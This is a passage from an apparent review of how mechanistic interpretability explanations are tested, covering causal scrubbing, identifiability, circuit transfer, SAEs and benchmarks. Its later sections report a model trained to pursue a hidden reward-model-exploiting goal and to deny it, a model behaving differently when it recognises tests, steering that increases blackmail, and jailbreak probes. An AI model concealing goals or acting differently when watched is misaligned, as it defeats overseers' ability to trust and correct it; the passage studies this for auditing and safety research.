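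1. List the activations that should be interchangeable. If A records only whether its digit is even, its activation for 2 should work as well as its activation for 4 or 8. Activations that play no part in the hypothesis can come from any input.
2. Choose a test input, such as 2 and 5. Copy A's activation from a random input with an even first digit, such as 8 and 3. Copy B's from another random input with an odd second digit, such as 6 and 1.
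3. Let the network finish its computation. It should still answer "odd", because $2 + 5$ is odd and the swaps kept everything that should matter.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average loss, a measure of error, with the loss of the unchanged network.

Say the loss is 0.10 for the unchanged network, 0.70 when all the swaps are completely random and 0.25 when they follow the hypothesis. The share of performance recovered is

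$$\frac{0.70 - 0.25}{0.70 - 0.10} = 0.75$$

So the hypothesis explains much of the network's performance but misses something. Perhaps A treats 0 differently from other even digits. The researcher can revise the hypothesis so that 0 is interchangeable only with 0 and rerun the test, preferably on new inputs.

Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model performs induction and how a network built for the task classifies parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One experiment on the Mary and John circuit uses similar logic. If duplicate-token and induction heads record where "John" first appeared, their outputs should be interchangeable between sentences that have different names in the same positions. Wang and colleagues found that swapping outputs between such sentences had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while swapping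 in outputs that pointed to a different position had at least 88% of that effect.

A high score in causal scrubbing is impressive only if the hypothesis permits many swaps, because a hypothesis that permits almost none will pass easily. Suppose the researcher claims only that the network uses both digits in some way. A's activation for 2 is then interchangeable only with its activation for another 2, so the test changes nothing important, and recovery would be 100% even though the hypothesis explains almost nothing.

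The average can also hide errors that cancel. If the original loss is 0.5 on every input, and the swaps raise it to 0.8 on half the inputs and lower it to 0.2 on the rest, the average stays at 0.5 even though the network's behaviour has changed on every input. Comparing the loss on each input would reveal this.

The full method can also require too much computation. It can treat every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. At each of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths even without counting the blocks of neurons. Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their experiments because it is often impractical.

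### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

None of these methods determines how good a score has to be. A faithfulness of 87% passes if the threshold is 80% but fails if it is 95%. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the result can nearly always find one that the explanation passes. Trying several analyses until one passes is another form of the multiple-comparisons problem.

For the comparison with an extra "Mary", Wang and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, which was enough to test whether repetition matters. If they had also used the three-step algorithm to predict an error rate between 40% and 60%, the observed 23.4% would have been clear evidence against the algorithm.

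In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) proposes four numerical thresholds, all set before the analysis. The main test case is a network with about 104,000 parameters that checks nested brackets. McCann wrote an explicit specification of how the network works and compared the two.

| Comparison between specification and network | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | KL divergence (a measure of how far they differ) below 0.0001 | Failed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
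| Weights | Squared error below 0.001 | Passed automatically |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |

The three automatic passes are not evidence for the explanation, as McCann acknowledges. The specification reuses the network's own weights, so the weights have to match. The method for predicting the effects is mathematically equivalent to measuring them, apart from small numerical errors. McCann had originally planned to write the specification independently as a program, and to predict the effects with a different method, which worked badly. The thresholds stayed the same, but the changes made three of the tests impossible to fail. Researchers therefore need to fix the whole procedure in advance, or at least check after any change that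 a wrong explanation could still fail.

When McCann used one network to predict the effects in others trained from different starting points, the correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, well short of 0.99. This was a real test, but the work is by one researcher and mostly concerns a tiny model, so it is weak evidence that such thresholds would be practical for large models.

Eftekharizadeh's procedure is more flexible about when the rules become fixed. Researchers split the data into three parts. They can revise their methods freely on the first, use the second to settle remaining choices such as which layer to change, and analyse the third only once. If the method fails this final test, they can't replace it and try again on the same data. Eftekharizadeh abandoned two methods during development and reported both. The study shows that the procedure is workable, but not that it leads to more accurate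 conclusions, because nobody ran the same project without it.

Lee and colleagues add that a good explanation should predict failures on new inputs before anyone observes them. They judge that causal and mechanistic research tends to produce weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses by Leavitt and Morcos's standard, and that it does better than research that relies on visualisation. Their position paper has no new experiments, so they argue for the standard without testing whether current methods can meet it.

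### Do strict tests stifle exploration?

Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step" and accept that a method can be useful for suggesting a hypothesis even if researchers need other methods to test it. They don't ask researchers to specify a hypothesis, a threshold and a refuting result before their first plot. Under that rule, researchers would miss anything they hadn't thought to look for, and Nanda's Othello project might never have found the neuron that led to its main result. Researchers can also use the first part of Eftekharizadeh's data to form hypotheses, since they can look at it as often as they like.

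Tests can also lead to discoveries. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all the known ones at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. McCann likewise credits three of the project's most useful findings to tests that failed clearly, though this is the researcher's own assessment.

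Some of these tests are quick to run. Software released by Shi and colleagues can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor, at least for models of the size they studied. Causal scrubbing takes more work, because the researcher has to specify what each part of the explanation does and which activations are interchangeable.

Strict tests would do more harm if researchers or reviewers used them to decide which explanations deserve publication. The Mary and John circuit failed all three idealised tests, but it did far better than chance, and researchers learned from it about backup heads and heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues published the circuit along with the greedy search it had failed, so later researchers knew where the explanation was incomplete.

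## Can several explanations fit, and does one hold for new inputs and models?

More than one explanation can pass every test a researcher sets. Identifiability is the question of whether the available evidence fits only one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, take the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. They count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if both simplify the network in the same way but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

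### Two reasons for a tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two sources of ambiguity, one of which is underspecification, or having too little evidence to choose between explanations. For example, Wang and colleagues' two rules for choosing between "Mary" and "John" give the same answer on every sentence of the original kind, so more of those sentences will never distinguish them.

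Overdetermination means that the network has several internal pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. Two researchers who find different pathways will both report a faithful circuit. Both circuits are real, and the researchers are wrong only in calling theirs *the* mechanism. With the two rules, by contrast, at least one explanation must be wrong.

The paper recommends reducing underspecification by restricting what counts as an explanation, for instance by allowing only simple probes. For overdetermination, it recommends more targeted interventions. For example, a researcher could remove one pathway and look for what still produces the answer. The paper associates underspecification mainly with probes and SAEs, and overdetermination with ablation and circuit search. This division isn't sharp, since the two rules about names came from a circuit study, and testing them on a new kind of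 sentence would separate them.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers usually find one explanation and can't tell how many others exist. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a network small enough to search almost exhaustively for explanations. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

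Even XOR has more than one algorithm. A network could compute "A or B, but not both", or it could compute "A without B, or B without A". The outputs always agree, but the intermediate values don't:

| A, B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

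Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways for explanations of how a network computed XOR. First, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways without contradicting the activations, for a total of about 45,500 interpretations. Second, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the evidence didn't determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

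So many explanations fit partly because XOR has only four combinations of inputs. Each neuron therefore takes few distinct values, and many ways of dividing them into 0s and 1s will fit. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

Making the network larger had the opposite effect. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a group of neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

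Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. That is reasonable, though the counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model would have.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

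To test whether a network uses an algorithm, a researcher needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The map usually picks out neurons or directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

Suppose a map $\phi$ splits an activation $h$ into $u$, which should hold the algorithm's variable, and $r$, which holds everything else. On another input, the same map gives $u'$ and $r'$. The researcher swaps the variable and lets the network continue from

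$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}(u', r)$$

The network's output should then match the algorithm's output after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute over patching along directions, uses a rotation for $\phi$, so the variable has to lie along fixed directions.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

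- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps

Intuitively, the map can act as a lookup table. It uses $h$ to determine the input and sets $u$ to the value the algorithm would have computed for it. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ returns an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map does the computation itself, much as an overly flexible probe can.

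The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task, which the proof didn't cover. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm whose single variable records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two names. Of the four Pythia model sizes reported, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a flexible non-linear map reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialised models of every size.

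Restricting the map to linear functions gives more informative results. For the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But the restriction helps only if the model stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues also say they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear result is more trustworthy. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

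Restricting the maps to linear ones can also change where a variable seems to be. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible maps did almost equally well in all three. A researcher who doesn't want to assume linearity can report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, but there is no agreed way to decide how much complexity is too much, and the debate about probes didn't settle this either.

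Testing the map on new inputs partly avoids this problem. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but had low accuracy on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that a map learned from some of them will work on the rest. A high score on familiar names is therefore weak evidence of a general mechanism for handling names.

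### Three accounts of how a network combines permutations

Identifiability is a problem even for well-understood tasks. In one well-known case, researchers disagree about networks that do simple mathematics by combining permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. The network receives two of the 120 rearrangements and has to predict the result of doing one after the other. It has only one hidden layer, and a researcher can check all 14,400 possible inputs.

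Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with each possible answer. The same method works for adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is a rotation of 30°. To add 5 and 9, the network would give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$2\cos\big(30^\circ \times (5 + 9 - c)\big)$$

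The score is 2 for $c = 2$, the right answer, and about 1.73 for $c = 1$ and $c = 3$. For permutations, the network needs larger matrices, but the score is again highest when the candidate equals the product of the inputs.

The evidence for the theory was extensive. It predicted that two patterns would explain most of the variance in the network's 120 output scores, and they explained 84.8%. Using only these patterns reduced the network's test loss by 70%. The predicted matrices also appeared in the weights and hidden activations. Ablating the parts that should matter under the theory destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did no harm.

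In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture but came to "completely different conclusions". They noticed that a neuron's input from each permutation took only a few distinct values. These values depended on which of several sets, called cosets, the permutation belonged to.

For example, a neuron might test whether the object that starts in position 1 ends in position 5. One permutation moves the object to an intermediate position, and the other determines which intermediate position leads to position 5. Suppose the five intermediate positions have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. One permutation contributes the value of the position where the object arrives, and the other subtracts the value of the position that leads to 5. If both are position 2, the sum is $2 - 2 = 0$. If the object arrives at position 2 but position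 4 leads to 5, the sum is $2 - (-2) = 4$, and the neuron activates, which indicates that the object does not end in position 5. The neuron can't output negative numbers, so others with the signs reversed cover the remaining cases. Tests for all 25 pairs of starting and final positions together identify the permutation.

Both accounts describe plausible algorithms and fit real features of the weights. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each had described individual neurons correctly but had left out how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. The coset account allowed many values for a neuron's weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

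In the unified account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, and each neuron depends on a pair of these vectors. This explains why both earlier patterns appeared. It also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs a set of at least 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. The rarer kind needs at least 10 vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

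### What the proof added

Stander and colleagues tested their coset account with interventions, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the account couldn't be true, and the results were again consistent with it. So the interventions couldn't show whether the account was right.

Wu and colleagues instead turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and the most that lead could differ in the real one. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the lead could differ by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

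Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should therefore give a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time than running every input takes. The table shows the results for 100 networks.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
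| Coset account | 0% | Not needed for comparison, since it guaranteed nothing |

The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups of networks. The unified account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues traced many of the failures to networks that lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, or whose neurons didn't fit together as the account required. Both older patterns were present in every network, so a researcher checking only for those patterns would have missed that about half the networks worked differently.

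The coset account could still be correct despite its 0% guarantee. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A low guarantee may only mean that nobody has found a good proof. A high one is strong evidence that the explanation captures why the network gets the answers right, but it doesn't rule out another explanation that does as well.

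An explanation of one of these networks carries over only partly to another. Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks consistently used the same kind of algorithm, with matrices drawn from the same short list known from mathematics. But which matrices a network used, how many, and in what order it learned them varied with its random starting weights. They conclude that studying one network isn't enough to know what the others do.

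### Different circuits for common and rare words

In language models, nobody can count all the explanations, but researchers can check whether circuits that look different also behave differently. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". They used five conditions of the same task. Four drew tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and the fifth sampled tokens according to their overall frequency. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and so obtained $5 \times 5 \times 3 = 75$ circuits.

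The circuits for different bands had different connections, and the ones for rare tokens were larger, but these differences don't show that the models have a separate mechanism for copying rare words. Connections found in only one band also helped on the others. In all the models except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between bands. Repeating the search within one band also produced different circuits that did the same thing.

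These tests might have failed to detect separate mechanisms, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the same analysis correctly found different circuits with different functions.

Makou and colleagues still can't rule out small differences. Their test could reliably detect an advantage for a circuit's own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. They also didn't look for specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement found the same pattern in all five models.

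The result also depended on how the circuits were run. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, even if the search selected only one of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and made it impossible to see which connections were needed.

### One circuit for two tasks

The opposite mistake is to find one circuit and assume it is one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed examples of two tasks, addition and entity binding, and searched for a single circuit. In entity binding, the model must identify which object is in which box after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". The table shows faithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits with the top 5% of connections. A score of 1 matches the full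 model, 0 matches the model with every connection ablated, and scores can fall below 0.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed examples did at least as well on both tasks as the separate circuits. It seems to combine them, since only 2% of its connections were in neither. Its faithfulness alone would give a researcher no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

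Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three names instead of two or a passive sentence instead of an active one. They compared 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, testing each variant's circuit on the other variant.

| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
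|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The circuit depended heavily on the dataset. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The number of separate mechanisms is less clear. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. But the researchers calculated their margin for noise by resampling the test prompts, not by repeating the circuit search, so some of these failures could come from an unlucky choice of connections.

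### Circuits that recur everywhere

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They studied six tasks in five models, with 1,000 examples per task. For each example, they selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks, then defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They did the same with individual MLP neurons.

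With Li and Subramani's main method for finding circuits, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's components but only 3.9% of its neurons. Component circuits therefore look much more reliable across examples, but they were less specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own component circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did, and a second method gave a gap of 5.4 points. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks that many tasks need. Ablating a task's neuron circuit hurt that task far more than others, but different examples mostly used different neurons.

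The choice of method affected the circuit found more than the choice of task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that the main method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Do these findings conflict?

| Study | What varied | Main test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues | How common the tokens were | Run each circuit on the other conditions | Different circuits, no reliable difference in function |
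| Rai and colleagues | The form of the prompt | Run each circuit on the other variants | Most circuits failed in at least one direction |
| Li and Subramani | The task | Remove one task's circuit and test the others | Components mostly shared, neurons more specific |

Makou and colleagues found one computation behind many circuits, while Rai and colleagues found signs of several mechanisms within one task, but the two studies varied different things. Adding a third name or asking about the eighth object can change what the model has to do, while changing how common a word is may not. The results agree where the tasks are most alike, with all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferring in both directions.

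Their results also agree that comparing the connections in two circuits can't replace running each circuit on the other's examples. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. Overlap still carries some information, since the median was 0.45 when neither circuit transferred.

Li and Subramani found nearly the same components for different tasks, while Rai and colleagues' circuits for addition and entity binding failed on each other's tasks. Both results can be true, because removing a circuit tests something different from running it alone. Removing an MLP block that every task needs will damage every task, but keeping that block won't make the model solve a task if other connections the task needs are missing. Two tasks can also use the same blocks through different connections. A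 researcher who wants to claim that a circuit is specific to a task should show both that the model can still do other tasks without the circuit and that it can do this task with the circuit alone.

Transfer is likely to be harder in realistic settings. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent that sometimes chose actions the page didn't offer. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% of these errors and disrupted 7% of valid actions, but much of the effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions. The agent also didn't always need that list. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same value before and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. This is another case of overdetermination, and because it affected only some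 examples, an average over all of them would hide it.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

The units of an explanation may not be unique either. The researcher chooses how many features an SAE has. If SAEs recovered the network's own basic units, a larger SAE should keep a smaller SAE's features and add any that were missing.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some added information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others were versions of features it already had. The researchers also trained another SAE on the directions of an existing SAE's features, and many of those features split into simpler parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether a model has an "Einstein" feature therefore depends partly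 on the size of the dictionary. The researchers suggest either looking for other ways to find basic units or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

### One true mechanism, or a model that answers questions?

Some researchers treat this ambiguity as a sign that their criteria are too weak. On this view, a network carries out one true algorithm, and better criteria should eventually single it out. As a possible step toward such criteria, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out.

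*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the other view and treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. To judge a surrogate, researchers have to specify which questions it should answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. Two different surrogates can both be good. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

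The second view fits the evidence from SAEs and circuits better, since so much depends on choices the researcher has to make. But identifiability still matters. Explanations that give the same answer on every tested input can give different answers on new ones, as the paper points out, and safety researchers often care most about inputs they haven't tested. A researcher can use any of the XOR network's thousands of explanations to predict its output, but not to predict what will happen after removing a neuron, because some of them will give different answers.

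Looking for one true mechanism is also more reasonable for some questions than for others. Whether a network has a second route to the answer is a question with a definite answer, which interventions can reveal. But if the network has two routes, there may be no definite answer to which one is the real mechanism.

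## How can an explanation be checked against a known answer or a practical task?

Researchers don't know in advance what mechanism a trained network uses, so they usually can't tell whether a method has found the right one or only a plausible one. To check a method, they can build networks whose mechanism is known from the start. They can also set a practical task, such as finding a goal that someone else has trained into a model, and see whether interpretability helps.

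### Networks with a known mechanism

Two of the circuits in Shi and colleagues' tests came from Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues released in 2023. Suppose a researcher uses Tracr to build a transformer that calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". A block of neurons can write 1 at every "x" and 0 at every other letter, and an attention head can then average these marks over all the positions so far. For the input "x a x x", the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. A circuit-finding method should find exactly that block and that head, so missing either one or adding another component is a mistake, whatever the method's faithfulness score.

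Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, leaves most weights at zero and adds no backup heads. A method could do well on these networks and still fail on a network whose features overlap or whose later layers make up for an ablation.

To get more realistic weights, Gupta, Arcuschin, Kwa and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained networks to follow a chosen circuit and collected them in *InterpBench*. They trained each network to give the right answers and to respond correctly when researchers replace an activation with one from another input. Replacing an activation in the circuit should change the output as the algorithm predicts, while replacing one outside the circuit should leave the output the same. Some of the networks follow Tracr programs, and one follows a version of the circuit for the Mary and John sentences.

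The third aim rules out backups outside the circuit, which ordinary networks often have. The training also relies on swapping activations, so it produces circuits that are easy to find that way. Failure on InterpBench is therefore a bad sign for a method, but success is only weak evidence that the method will work on GPT-2.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), covers four tasks and five models, most of them ordinary language models. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients, or learn which connections to keep, were best at finding circuits. The benchmark also tests how well methods locate a particular variable inside a model, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search did best at this, and SAE features did no better than individual neurons.

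The comparison behind that second result isn't entirely fair. Distributed alignment search is trained on examples of the variable it is meant to find, and its training objective closely resembles the benchmark's test. An SAE learns its features without any information about which variable will be tested. MIB also has no known correct circuits for the ordinary models, so it has to evaluate their circuits by faithfulness, despite the problems with that measure.

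Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the same benchmark. Three teams improved on the earlier circuit results, partly by combining several methods. Another team used non-linear maps to improve the search for variables. Sutter and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about such maps, since a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

### A goal that four teams had to find

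Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model a hidden goal and asked four teams to look for anything worrying about the model. The teams did not know the goal or how the model had been trained.

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about faults in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit most of these faults. The model also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just specific habits. Further training taught it not to admit the goal when asked.

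Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Between them, they used SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal its goal. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not find the goal.

The three successful teams had access to both the model's weights and its training data, so the comparison can't show which made the difference, or whether interpretability helped. With only four teams, the teams' skill could matter as much as either. In a follow-up, Marks and colleagues also found that searching the training data by meaning, which doesn't require access to the model's activations, was a good baseline.

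*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, raises the same problem. A small fraction of the data was obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. The team still considers the audit great work but is unsure the same methods would find a goal that developed without anyone writing documents about it.

The way researchers plant a goal may also leave detectable traces in the model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran models on unrelated text before and after training on a narrow subject, and calculated the average difference in activations on the first few tokens. When they steered the trained model by adding this difference to its activations, it produced text that resembled the training data, even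 though the prompt didn't mention the subject. For example, a model trained on false claims about baking might start writing about baking.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to a language model and asked it to work out what the training was about. It did much better than a language model that could only question the trained model. The traces appeared in models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and for several kinds of training, including training on invented documents, which Marks and colleagues had also used.

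This makes planted goals a less convincing test. A method may find one because the training has left its subject active almost everywhere, and a goal that emerged from ordinary training might not leave that trace. Researchers can make these tests harder by mixing ordinary text into the training data, which largely removed the traces. Minder and colleagues didn't examine Marks and colleagues' model, whose training was more elaborate, so we don't know how much such traces affected the audit.

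### A real goal and a measurable stand-in

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) mainly argues for a way to choose and judge projects. The team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and wanted other researchers to consider doing the same. The paper recommends starting from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI systems, which it calls a North Star, and then choosing a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

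One example of a proxy task comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The real goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress test awareness in a current model that has it. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

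The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it. This result is the team's main argument for trying simple methods first. The team suggests spending a few days on prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before developing a more complicated method. The complicated method is justified only if it does something the simple ones can't.

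Some projects can't start with a proxy task. For open exploration, Google DeepMind recommends choosing a setting where useful discoveries seem likely and fixing a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, though it says the right length depends on how long experiments take. At the end, the researchers should look for a task that tests what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on after at most one extension.

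The test can be simple, such as predicting what an intervention will do, but it shouldn't depend only on interpretability concepts. The team would trust a steering vector that increases blackmail more than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that affects the output and whose top-activating examples are about being tested. That seems right because top-activating examples can easily mislead, although an increase in blackmail could have more than one cause.

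### Better reconstructions, but not better probes

This change of approach came in large part from the team's own work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features. It succeeded, but couldn't say what the smaller error allowed anyone to do. By its own account, it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make activations understandable.

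The team learned more by using SAEs as detectors. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, so it should work better on new kinds of data. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported a test of this idea. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on other datasets that included new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) and requests that only looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

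An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of data but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap for single features.

Part of the reason is that SAEs lose information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar data, these probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the real activations, but on new data they scored 0.048 lower. A reconstruction that seems almost perfect on familiar data can therefore leave out information that matters on new data. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts,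 in which case even a perfect SAE might not help.

A single task might suit SAEs badly, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, with questions as varied as whether a headline had made the front page and whether an athlete played basketball. It tested whether SAE probes would help an imaginary researcher who already had five other kinds of classifier. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. This avoids trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

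With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder, because an SAE's ready-made concepts should help most when data are poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or randomly mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions.

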